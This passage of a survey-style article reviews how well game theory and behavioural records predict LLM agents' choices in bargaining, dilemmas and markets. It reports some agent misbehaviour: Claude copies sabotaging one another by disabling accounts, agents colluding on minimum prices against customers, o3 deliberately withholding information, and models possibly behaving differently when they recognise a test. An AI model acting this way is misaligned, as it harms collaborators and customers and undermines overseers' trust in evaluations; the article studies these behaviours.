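In bargaining, with Google's Gemma 2 as the observer, AUC rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.72 with two, 0.75 with four, 0.79 with eight and 0.83 with sixteen. In negotiation, AUC for one observer rose less, from 0.81 with no earlier games to 0.85 with sixteen. The table compares methods with sixteen earlier games (K = 16).

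| Method | AUC in bargaining | AUC in negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Table without the observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Table with the best observer | 0.831 | 0.852 |

The observer thus added between four and five points (a point is 0.01). The full method beat direct prompting by more than six points, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the language model in the top row was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. In a small trial with reasoning on, direct prompting tied with the full method in bargaining at K = 8 (0.860 against 0.857) and lost at K = 16 (0.806 against 0.881). Current models are far stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so direct prompting might do much better now.

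The stated preferences of the observer model, Gemma, for accepting or rejecting were only slightly better than guessing in bargaining (AUC 0.55) and worse than guessing in negotiation (AUC 0.40). Yet its hidden state improved the forecasts in both games. Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap between decoded and stated beliefs, and they warn that tests based on stated probabilities can mislead in either direction.

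For the size of the next offer, the measure is *R-squared*:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

An R-squared of 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative value means the forecast was worse than guessing the average. In bargaining with K = 16, the observer raised the median R-squared from 0.62 to about 0.67 and cut the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, or 14 percent. In negotiation the observer made no clear difference, since the table without it already scored 0.86. Direct prompting scored −0.3 in bargaining.

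Shapira and colleagues also removed columns from the table to see which mattered. In negotiation, AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.62 without the columns that describe the game, but only to 0.82 without the column that identifies the agent. Most of the accuracy there came from variables that a game theorist would have included anyway, such as the price and the number of rounds left. The agent's record mattered more in bargaining, where removing the identity column lowered AUC by five points.

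The result fits the view well, because on this view theory's role is to choose the columns. However, Shapira and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of learning from records, not with an equilibrium or QRE forecast. Their results show that a short record is useful, but not that it predicts better than theory.

### Calibration scenarios

A forecaster who can run a new agent can record its choices in test situations, called *calibration scenarios*, and use them to predict its choices elsewhere, rather than relying on games it has already played. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game scenarios. Their method needed only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict held-out behaviour with an R-squared of 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best.

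An R-squared of 0.51 means that the squared error is about half what it would be if the forecaster always guessed the average, so the typical error, which is the square root, is about 70 percent as large. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the forecasts would typically be off by about 21 points, or by 16 points at the best R-squared. That is impressive for ten scenarios, but too imprecise to distinguish an agent that cooperates 70 percent of the time from one that cooperates half the time.

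The same experiments show why each model needs its own calibration. When Za and colleagues instructed models to be "rational", some model families reacted in the opposite way to others. A forecaster who measured an instruction's effect on one model could therefore predict a change in the wrong direction for another. The models also differed markedly in how readily they forgave a partner and how they exploited one.

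Za and colleagues traced models' apparent special treatment of copies of themselves to *policy correlation*, the degree to which two agents' choices go together. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. A predictor therefore needs to include how closely the two agents' choices are linked, since recording only whether the opponent is a copy would miss this effect. The effect would also need to be estimated separately for each model, because *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models vary drastically in how they respond to signs that another agent is similar.

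### Recognising known strategies

Some researchers try to summarise an agent's past decisions by naming a familiar strategy that fits them. If an agent plays tit-for-tat, for example, the name is enough to predict its reply to any move by its partner. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated artificial games between players that followed one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay, lose-shift. They added random errors to 5 percent of moves and trained classifiers to identify the rule. The best classifier, a neural network for sequences, identified it correctly about 94 percent of the time.

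Huynh and colleagues then applied this classifier to ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models, keeping only the games it classified with more than 90 percent confidence. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 percent) and GPT-4o (34.1 percent), while "always cooperate" was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 percent). In their conclusion, they describe Llama as frequently defecting in every round, which is inconsistent with the 46.5 percent figure.

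The 94 percent figure applies only to players that follow one of the four rules. The classifier has to choose one of four labels, even for an agent that does something else. Han and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, looked for exact matches in newer models and found that most games matched none of the rules. These games received about 95 percent of the tit-for-tat labels and 97 percent of the win-stay, lose-shift labels. Han and colleagues therefore treat a label as a resemblance, which is much less useful for prediction. For example, an agent that departs from tit-for-tat in two rounds out of ten may do so in the very rounds that follow a defection.

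Researchers can also search for the rule instead of picking it from a list. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that describe how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them step by step. People can read the resulting programs, so researchers can use theory afterwards to explain what the search found.

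### Predicting one agent and predicting a group

A regulator may care more about where a whole market ends up than about one agent's next move. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether better predictions of individuals lead to better predictions of the group. Each agent in a network of 32 agreed or disagreed with a statement, and could change its opinion over eight rounds as it interacted with its neighbours. The agents weren't playing for payoffs. The main analysis used 9,455 recorded runs with four language models.

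Itkin fitted simple statistical models of how an agent updates its opinion and tested them in two ways. In the individual test, the model based each prediction on the recorded opinions up to that point. In the group test, it had only the starting opinions and generated all later rounds from those and its own earlier predictions.

Information about neighbours' opinions improved the individual predictions in all 16 combinations of language model, type of question and test setting. It also improved the group forecasts on average when the questions were new. When the networks were new as well, the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In one combination, Llama 3.1 8B on subjective questions with new networks, the two tests ranked the predictors in opposite orders:

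| What the predictor uses | Log loss for individuals | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own opinions and the round | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The same, plus the group average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The same, plus neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

A group error of 0.531 is very large, because full agreement is 1 on this scale and full disagreement is −1. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because the reversal was so clear. Neighbours' opinions reduced the group error in 14 of the 16 combinations, so this case isn't typical.

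Feedback is one way a small prediction error can become large. Suppose agents agree with a statement half the time, but a predictor puts the chance at 52 percent. This adds less than 0.001 to the log loss, too little for any practical test to detect. If agents tend to follow the majority, so that any lean away from an even split grows by half each round, the two-point error grows to 23 points after six rounds.

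Correlation between agents is another source of error. For the two drivers described earlier, who both switch sides of the road every day, a forecast of 50 percent left is perfectly calibrated for each. But a simulation that draws their choices separately would predict crashes that never happen. Itkin separates these two sources of error mathematically and shows that better individual forecasts lower the upper bound on the group error, though the actual error can still rise within that bound.

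In a later test with 24 new statements, Itkin gave the predictors data from three rounds and had them forecast the next three. For agents running on Alibaba's Qwen, the best model used only two numbers, the chance that an agent that agrees now will agree next round and the chance that an agent that disagrees now will agree next round. Its squared error was less than a tenth that of a network model adjusted to the same three rounds. Anyone who forecasts a market from models of its individual agents should therefore test the market forecast directly and compare it with a model this simple.

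### When the situation changes

The usual objection to this approach is that an agent's past decisions reflect the conditions in which it made them, so they may not predict what it does under new ones. The hackathon study is a weaker test of this objection than its 91 unfamiliar agents might suggest. Each version of a student's agent met at most five bargaining set-ups, so its earlier games and its test games largely had the same rules. The study also counted each revised version as a new agent, so it didn't test whether an old version's decisions predict the next version's.

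A small change in the rules can greatly change how agents behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which four small open-weight models could exchange one sentence before they chose. Across four repeated games, the share of rounds in which a model switched its action fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. A predictor trained on the silent games would have predicted far too much switching in the games with messages.

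Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change the best responses or equilibria, but Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of decisions at one scale and 91 percent at another. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano and 8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest shifts came at the low end of the payoff scale, which may be why Foster saw little change between prizes of $10 and $1,000. A forecaster who used Grok's cooperation rate at its least cooperative scale to predict its decisions at its most cooperative one would have had a log loss of 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50 percent each time.

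Defenders of the view can fairly reply that theory did no better here, because equilibrium predicts defection in every round, whatever the scale. They would vary the scale while collecting the agent's decisions and record it with each one. The same remedy works for rivals. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, trained a predictor on people's encounters with one set of artificial agents and tested it on their encounters with another. Forecasters could also test predictors of AI agents like this. But this remedy only covers changes that someone thought to record.

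Records can also leave the reason for a choice unclear. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 235B and Grok cooperated more when prompted with "You are selfish" than with "You are cooperative". The prompts stated the payoffs as penalties to minimise, but the Arabic and Chinese versions also included an instruction to maximise a reward. A selfish agent that mistook the penalties for rewards would cooperate, because cooperating always gives the higher number (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). Han and colleagues' data don't establish whether this happened. If it did, the same agents would probably defect in the same games with the penalties restated as rewards, and a predictor trained only on the original games would miss this change.

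New incentives are the hardest case for this view. Suppose a platform introduces a fine of 3 for each defection in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Defecting now earns 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator and −2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. Game theory predicts that an agent that cares about its payoff will switch to cooperation. The agent's past decisions, all made without fines, give no reason to expect this switch.

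One reply is to infer an agent's beliefs from its past decisions, then work out what it would do under a new incentive. Suppose an action gains 1 point if a claim is true and loses 3 if it's false. The action is worth taking only if the claim is more than 75 percent likely. If the loss falls to 1 point, the threshold drops to 50 percent. A forecaster who has inferred that the agent considers the claim 60 percent likely can predict that it will now act, even without having seen it face the smaller loss.

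*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this idea by inferring beliefs from some of a model's answers and using them to predict its other decisions, including decisions in a new domain. More capable models came closer to acting on a threshold, while predictions for weaker models became much less accurate in harder tests. In a game, though, the relevant belief is about what another agent will do. The fine changes that agent's incentives too, so a belief inferred from decisions made before the fine may be out of date. To update it, the forecaster needs some account of how the agents will adjust to each other, which equilibrium and learning models are meant to provide.

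## The view that simple games say little about deployed agents

Most tests of the approaches described so far use small games with stated payoffs, and some researchers doubt that it matters much which approach best predicts play in those games. Deployed agents haggle over goods, work in shared codebases and set prices. An agent's choices in a prisoner's dilemma may reveal little about how it will do these tasks.

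Cecilia Elena Tilli argues for this view in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She gives five reasons: the games are too simple, their wording affects the results, the models' training data probably included material about them, current agents pursue goals weakly, and models may detect that they are being tested. She worries, among other things, that test results could be falsely reassuring, because a model may cooperate in a game for reasons that won't hold once it controls real resources.

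### Simple games and their wording

Small games make it easy to classify a choice as cooperative or not, but hard to tell what the choice implies about behaviour elsewhere. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of states on the brink of war, which have private information about their own strength, can negotiate for long periods, and can partly monitor each other. A four-cell payoff table leaves out all three features. In richer games, failures to cooperate are harder to interpret, because an agent in a complicated negotiation may be unwilling to cooperate or may just have lost track of the negotiation.

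It can also be unclear which small game a real situation resembles. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, took 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks and had GPT-5.1 decide which of six standard two-player games could describe each one. It found strategic interaction in only 604 entries, and matched those to three games each on average. The choice of game matters. If an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, theory predicts that both sides arm, but if it's a stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium too. (The instructions encouraged generous matching, so the real ambiguity may be smaller.)

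The best defence of simple games is that they can give a lower bound on failure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) deliberately made helping easy and ensured that the helper lost nothing by it. They argue that agents that fail to help each other under those conditions will probably do worse when helping takes effort or conflicts with their own interests. The same reasoning doesn't extend to successes, because a model that helps under those conditions may stop when it would lose something by helping.

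Tilli's point about wording has strong support. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47 percent of the time when the game was presented as a story, but models chose the equilibrium action about 91 percent of the time when they saw only the payoffs. A forecaster can respond by testing an agent with the wording it will see in deployment, but has to know that wording in advance. A more realistic experiment has the same problem, because it also has to be worded in some way.

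### Games in the training data

Language models have probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and this may shape their play in ways that don't carry over to unfamiliar situations. In the beauty contests compared earlier, o1 did much worse when the familiar target of two-thirds became four-thirds, which is some evidence of this.

A good way to test whether a model is relying on memory is to change a well-known game so that the usual answer scores worse. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes such a test using the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. A responder maximising its points should now reject an offer of 30, so a model that accepts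 it is probably repeating the usual answer. Another version keeps the payoffs but changes the story and the action labels, which tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the familiar wording.

The best evidence against the memory explanation comes from disguised games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models made mistakes even in tic-tac-toe and in Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, and that disguising the games made little difference to how well they played. If faulty memories of familiar positions had caused the mistakes, the disguise should have changed their performance, so the result suggests errors in reasoning. But the models often recognised the disguised game from its rules alone, so they may still have relied on memory.

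Two other replies are weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that a classic game is a class of games with different payoffs, so seeing some of them in training doesn't reveal the answer to another. That rules out memorised numbers, but a model could still have memorised a habit, such as cooperating in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas very differently, although they had presumably read the same literature. Later training could also explain those differences, by making models draw on different parts of what they had read.

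### How strongly agents pursue goals

If an agent is bad at pursuing its goal, it may cooperate only because it failed to notice that defecting would serve that goal better. This was a reasonable worry in 2025. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then checked whether the model applied those abilities to a larger task. Most models did not fully use those abilities, especially when they had to gather information.

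Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with more recent agents, in which three copies of a Claude model worked on the same software project. Each copy was told to rewrite the program in a different language, and the instructions didn't mention the others. Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts.

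The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent had first locked the others out. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks.

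Agents in a cybersecurity test also gave up their own chances of finishing a task to help a group. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, documented these cases, and i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) described them. In one case, other agents repeatedly urged an agent to carry out an experiment that would effectively end its run, and it eventually agreed.

Agents that work hard at an assigned task may still ignore the payoffs in a game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) used a collective-risk game, in which players pay into a common fund and may lose the money they kept if the fund misses its target. If the probability of that loss is zero, a player that wants money should pay nothing. Most models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When asked separately, several ranked the options correctly and changed the ranking as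 the risk changed, but they still paid the same amount.

By autumn 2026, the premise is out of date as a claim about what agents can do. Agents pursue assigned tasks vigorously, and several can work out which choice has the best payoff, but many still don't maximise a payoff merely because a prompt states it. Tilli's warning about cooperation still holds, but for a different reason, since cooperation may be a default that has little to do with incentives. The collective-risk experiment also supports the use of simple games, because it exposed this default by changing a single number, which would be difficult in a real workplace.

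### Whether models notice the test

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and Tilli thinks simulated dilemmas are especially easy to recognise because they look very unlike current uses of AI. To check for this, Cobben and colleagues had a model read the written reasoning of ten others and look for signs that they had recognised the test and changed their behaviour to pass. Such signs appeared at an average rate of 0.34 percent, and no model exceeded 2 percent.

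This makes it unlikely that models were openly gaming the test in those scenarios, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Sobotka and colleagues' probes, described earlier, found information inside models that the models' stated answers didn't reflect. A stronger check would put the same decision in an obvious test and in the middle of an ordinary work task, and compare the choices.

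### Measuring properties of agents

Tilli proposes that researchers evaluate agents by measuring separate properties instead of using whole dilemmas. Some studies would establish how a property affects outcomes when agents interact. For example, earlier experiments found that groups of agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Other studies would measure how far a particular agent has the property, ideally with many different tasks so that the result does not depend on a single wording.

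Her list, which grew out of a workshop, has 27 properties in five groups:

| Group | Example | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | Altruism | Does it help others at a cost to itself? |
| Modelling itself and others | Baseline assumptions | What does it assume about an unknown agent? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep promises that become costly? |
| Norms | Third-party sanctioning | Does it punish agents that break rules? |
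| Strategy | Exploitability | How easily can others take advantage of it? |

Several of these properties are inputs to game theory. Altruism changes an agent's payoffs, and baseline assumptions are its beliefs about other players. Suppose an agent values each point its partner gets at w points of its own. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/4.

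A forecaster who measured a w of 0.8 in tasks about sharing money could therefore predict that the agent will cooperate whatever its partner does. A w of 0.4 gives the odder prediction that the agent will cooperate if it expects its partner to defect, and defect if it expects its partner to cooperate. An experimenter could then run the game to test the prediction. Tilli accepts simulated dilemmas as tests of what measured properties imply.

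Yadav and colleagues show how an experiment can separate two properties that a single cooperation score combines. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, which other copies often held. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and they kept any piece they sent. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue, but each agent's payoff depended only on the tasks it completed. A simple program that always requested the pieces it needed, sent the pieces others requested and submitted its finished tasks completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

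A group can fall short of this because its agents don't answer requests, or because they don't properly ask for pieces or submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
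| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did badly when nothing was automated, but for opposite reasons. Flash answered well but managed its own tasks poorly, while o3 did nearly everything right once it no longer needed other copies to answer. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information, and they found explicit reasoning about withholding in agents' private notes.

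The figures for o3-mini make this less certain. It answered 95 percent of requests when nothing was automated, yet its output fell by two-thirds when requests became automatic. The automatic system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so some of the drop may come from the number of requests rather than unwillingness to answer them.

In this experiment, an agent gets the same payoff whether it sends information or withholds it, so game theory doesn't predict which an agent that cares only about its own payoff will do. A small bonus for each truthful answer makes sending the better choice. Yadav and colleagues found that such a bonus improved cooperation in the models that had withheld information, as game theory predicts.

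The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, published a similar plan, Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, in June 2024. Taylor proposed to identify properties that make catastrophic conflict between AI systems more likely, measure them, and find out what kinds of training, prompting or scaffolding cause them. Candidate properties include spite (a preference for thwarting others), a preference for risk, and a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately.

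One experiment in the plan is to train a model to act selfishly in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then test it in situations where a selfish agent might do better by cooperating. If the model still defects, it has learned to defect out of habit rather than to pursue its own interest. That would fit Caiata and colleagues' finding that training on the prisoner's dilemma gave no meaningful help in the game Harmony, where cooperating is always best.

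Researchers who measure an agent's properties still have to generalise from tests to deployment. Taylor concedes that they can't simulate high-stakes conflicts between powerful systems well enough to confirm that the measurements predict behaviour in them. The proposed alternative is to check whether a measurement predicts behaviour in every setting researchers can create, whether different measures of the same property agree, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. Tilli adds that the properties overlap, that the results may depend on exactly how researchers define them, and that current models' propensities come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes may have quite different propensities.

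Clifton argued that experiments on present systems could still be useful because some features of the deep learning of the time may persist in much more powerful systems, and the results would then apply directly. Even if those features don't persist, he argued, the experiments can lay the groundwork for studying later systems. The strongest agents of 2026 are still deep neural networks, so some features have persisted so far. But this supports reusing methods and general mechanisms more than particular numbers, because a measured rate of cooperation can change with the next model, as the software conflicts between Claude models showed.

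### Realistic stories with simple payoffs

*GT-HarmBench* keeps the simple games but replaces their bare payoffs with detailed stories. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. GPT-5.1 matched games to each risk and wrote stories to fit them, and Cobben and colleagues kept 1,535 stories after filtering (an earlier release had 2,009). Fifteen models then answered for both sides, and a pair of answers counted as a success if it gave the highest total payoff. The average success rate was 61 percent.

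| Game | Average success | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination | 80% | 50% | 92% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium prediction is that players defect. This fits Grok 4.1 Fast, which cooperated 2 percent of the time, but is almost always wrong for Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperated 98 percent of the time. So knowing the game is not enough to predict what a given model will do.

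Game theory helps explain one of the failures. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts to the stories of all the games, which generally improved results. In Chicken, however, mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, which is the best response to that expectation, but the other side reasoned the same way and drove straight on too.

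These stories answer the complaint about bare payoff tables better than the complaint about simplicity. The model still makes one choice between two actions, and nothing happens afterwards. GPT-5.1 also wrote each story to fit a chosen game, so the results can't show that the real risk has those payoffs.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and open-ended negotiation. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without human involvement. In the market whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

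Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. People's goods and instructions stayed the same, so these two markets test the effect of the negotiator's ability.

People whose agent was Opus made about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. Anthropic compared prices for items that sold more than once across the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so switching from a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer to an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer would raise it by about a quarter. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when the seller's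 agent was Haiku and $65 for the same bicycle when it was Opus.

Both price effects were statistically significant, but Anthropic didn't control which deals took place, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better trading partners. People barely noticed the difference, rating deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those by Haiku agents 4.06 on a seven-point fairness scale centred on 4.

Standard bargaining theory starts from the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay. If these are $30 and $80, any price in between benefits both. If the two are equally patient and have no other options, the usual prediction is around $55, whoever negotiates for them. The price gaps in Project Deal count against the claim that the negotiator doesn't matter. A defender of the theory could reply that Haiku acted as if it were less patient or misjudged what the other side would accept.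 The theory allows for both, but a forecaster would then have to measure them for each model.

In the same experiment, sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect, and buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. Employees chose their own instructions, however, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models.

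Project Deal can't show whether agents split the gains from trade equally or how many worthwhile trades they missed. Both would require knowing the most a buyer would pay for each item, and interviews of under ten minutes could hardly establish that for more than 500 items. Project Deal also can't test Rubinstein's prediction about patience, because the software gave agents turns at random and Anthropic didn't vary how much agents lost by waiting. All the agents were Claude models acting for colleagues, so the prices may also be a poor guide to bargaining between rival firms.

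### Groups of similar agents

Many agents in a market or software team may be built on the same model, and Anthropic's August 2026 experiments suggest that such agents can behave very similarly. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

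As with the two drivers described earlier, a forecast can be badly wrong if it treats such agents' choices as independent. Suppose 30 agents share a system that can handle ten jobs, and each submits a job with probability one-third. If they choose independently, the system will usually receive between five and 15 jobs. If they all make the same choice, it receives 30 jobs a third of the time and none otherwise, though the average is still ten. In one of Anthropic's runs, agents competing for a shared queue made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

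Similar behaviour can also help agents at their customers' expense. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs competed on price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and when they didn't, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

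Agents can also fail as a group at a task each could do alone if it had all the facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other to be better were divided among them. All four had the same goal of choosing correctly, so pooling their information would have served everyone. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent.

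Tests of single agents would miss this failure. In *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), a later version of her argument, Tilli therefore distinguishes properties observable in one agent from those that appear only when agents interact. Researchers have to put agents together to measure the second kind, and the results may depend on which agents they choose.

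## Whether more capable models play closer to equilibrium

If people miss equilibrium mainly because they lack ability, more capable agents should come closer to it. Teo saw this pattern in earlier findings that models built for extended reasoning contribute less than other models in public goods games, as equilibrium predicts. But if training, prompts and partners shape play more than ability does, there may be no such trend.

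Greater capability could bring an agent's play closer to equilibrium in several ways. The agent might get better at working out what others know and will do, which it needs to find an equilibrium. It might act more consistently on its beliefs. It might also come to care only about its own payoff, but that would be a change of goal, which greater capability doesn't require. Experiments up to November 2026 give good evidence that stronger models act more consistently on their beliefs. Stronger models also find the equilibrium more often in easier games, but not in the hardest game researchers have used to compare them. There is no general trend towards selfishness.

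### A test of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The games included auctions, bargaining, prisoner's dilemmas and beauty contests. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the payoffs, the full history and the total number of rounds.

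The models differed little on some measures. Their scores in coordination games ran from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6 percent of the average. For strategic depth, which covers games that reward several steps of reasoning, the standard deviation was 11 percent of the average. Cooperation varied much more, from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of about half the average. Affonso concluded that models share a competitive rationality but differ in how willing they are to cooperate.

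The coordination score measures agreement between players, not how close they are to equilibrium. It counts how often two players' choices matched, and in a game like the stag hunt they can match at either of two equilibria. Affonso reports that models came close to equilibrium in matching pennies and in auctions where bidding one's true value is optimal, but gives no figures for how close. The scores also show little sign of changing with capability. The most expensive model cost about 30 times as much per match as the cheapest, but the two did not differ detectably in coordination, competition or strategic depth.

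The cooperation rates are easier to compare with equilibrium, but each pools ten games. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and three are public goods games. The other three involve harvesting a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to visit a crowded bar. Equilibrium predicts no cooperation in eight of the ten, all except the shared resource and bar games.

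The rates also combine results from all of a model's opponents, and not every model had the same ones. Sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five matches per pairing in each game. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each.

This matters because most models responded strongly to what their partner had just done. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 5 percent after its partner defected. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 69 and 5 percent. But Opus's partners had just cooperated in 72 percent of these decisions, and Haiku's in only 50 percent. With partners as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time after the opening round instead of 37 percent, which would close nearly half the gap between them.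 (This is a rough estimate, since a model's own cooperation also makes some partners more cooperative.)

### Opposite trends across versions

Affonso found that OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive versions, while Google's became much more cooperative.

| Models | Cooperation rate, oldest version first | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% | Models and fixed strategies |
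| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% | Models and fixed strategies |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Fixed strategies |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% | Models and fixed strategies |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% | Fixed strategies |

Affonso reports a 33-fold decline for OpenAI, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, but this compares a Mini model with a Nano model. Among Mini models alone, the rate fell about eightfold. The full-size models show no steady decline, and Google's rise partly reversed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for full-size and Pro models are less precise because each is based on only 56 to 90 matches.

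Both developers' small models became more capable over these versions, so capability alone can't explain why one line moved towards equilibrium and the other moved away. Differences in training are the most likely cause, although Affonso's data can't show which ones. Affonso also argues that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. That claim fits Anthropic's four larger models, which all fell between 69.0 and 71.5 percent, much better than OpenAI's eight models, which ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent.

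A cooperation rate measured on one version of a model may be badly wrong for the next. A company that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have replaced an agent that cooperated half the time with one that almost never did.

### The last round

Cooperating in the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma is never a best response to the stated payoffs. Affonso found that in that round some models still cooperated in most matches, some switched to defection, and others had been defecting all along. The rates below again pool the ten games and all opponents.

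| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
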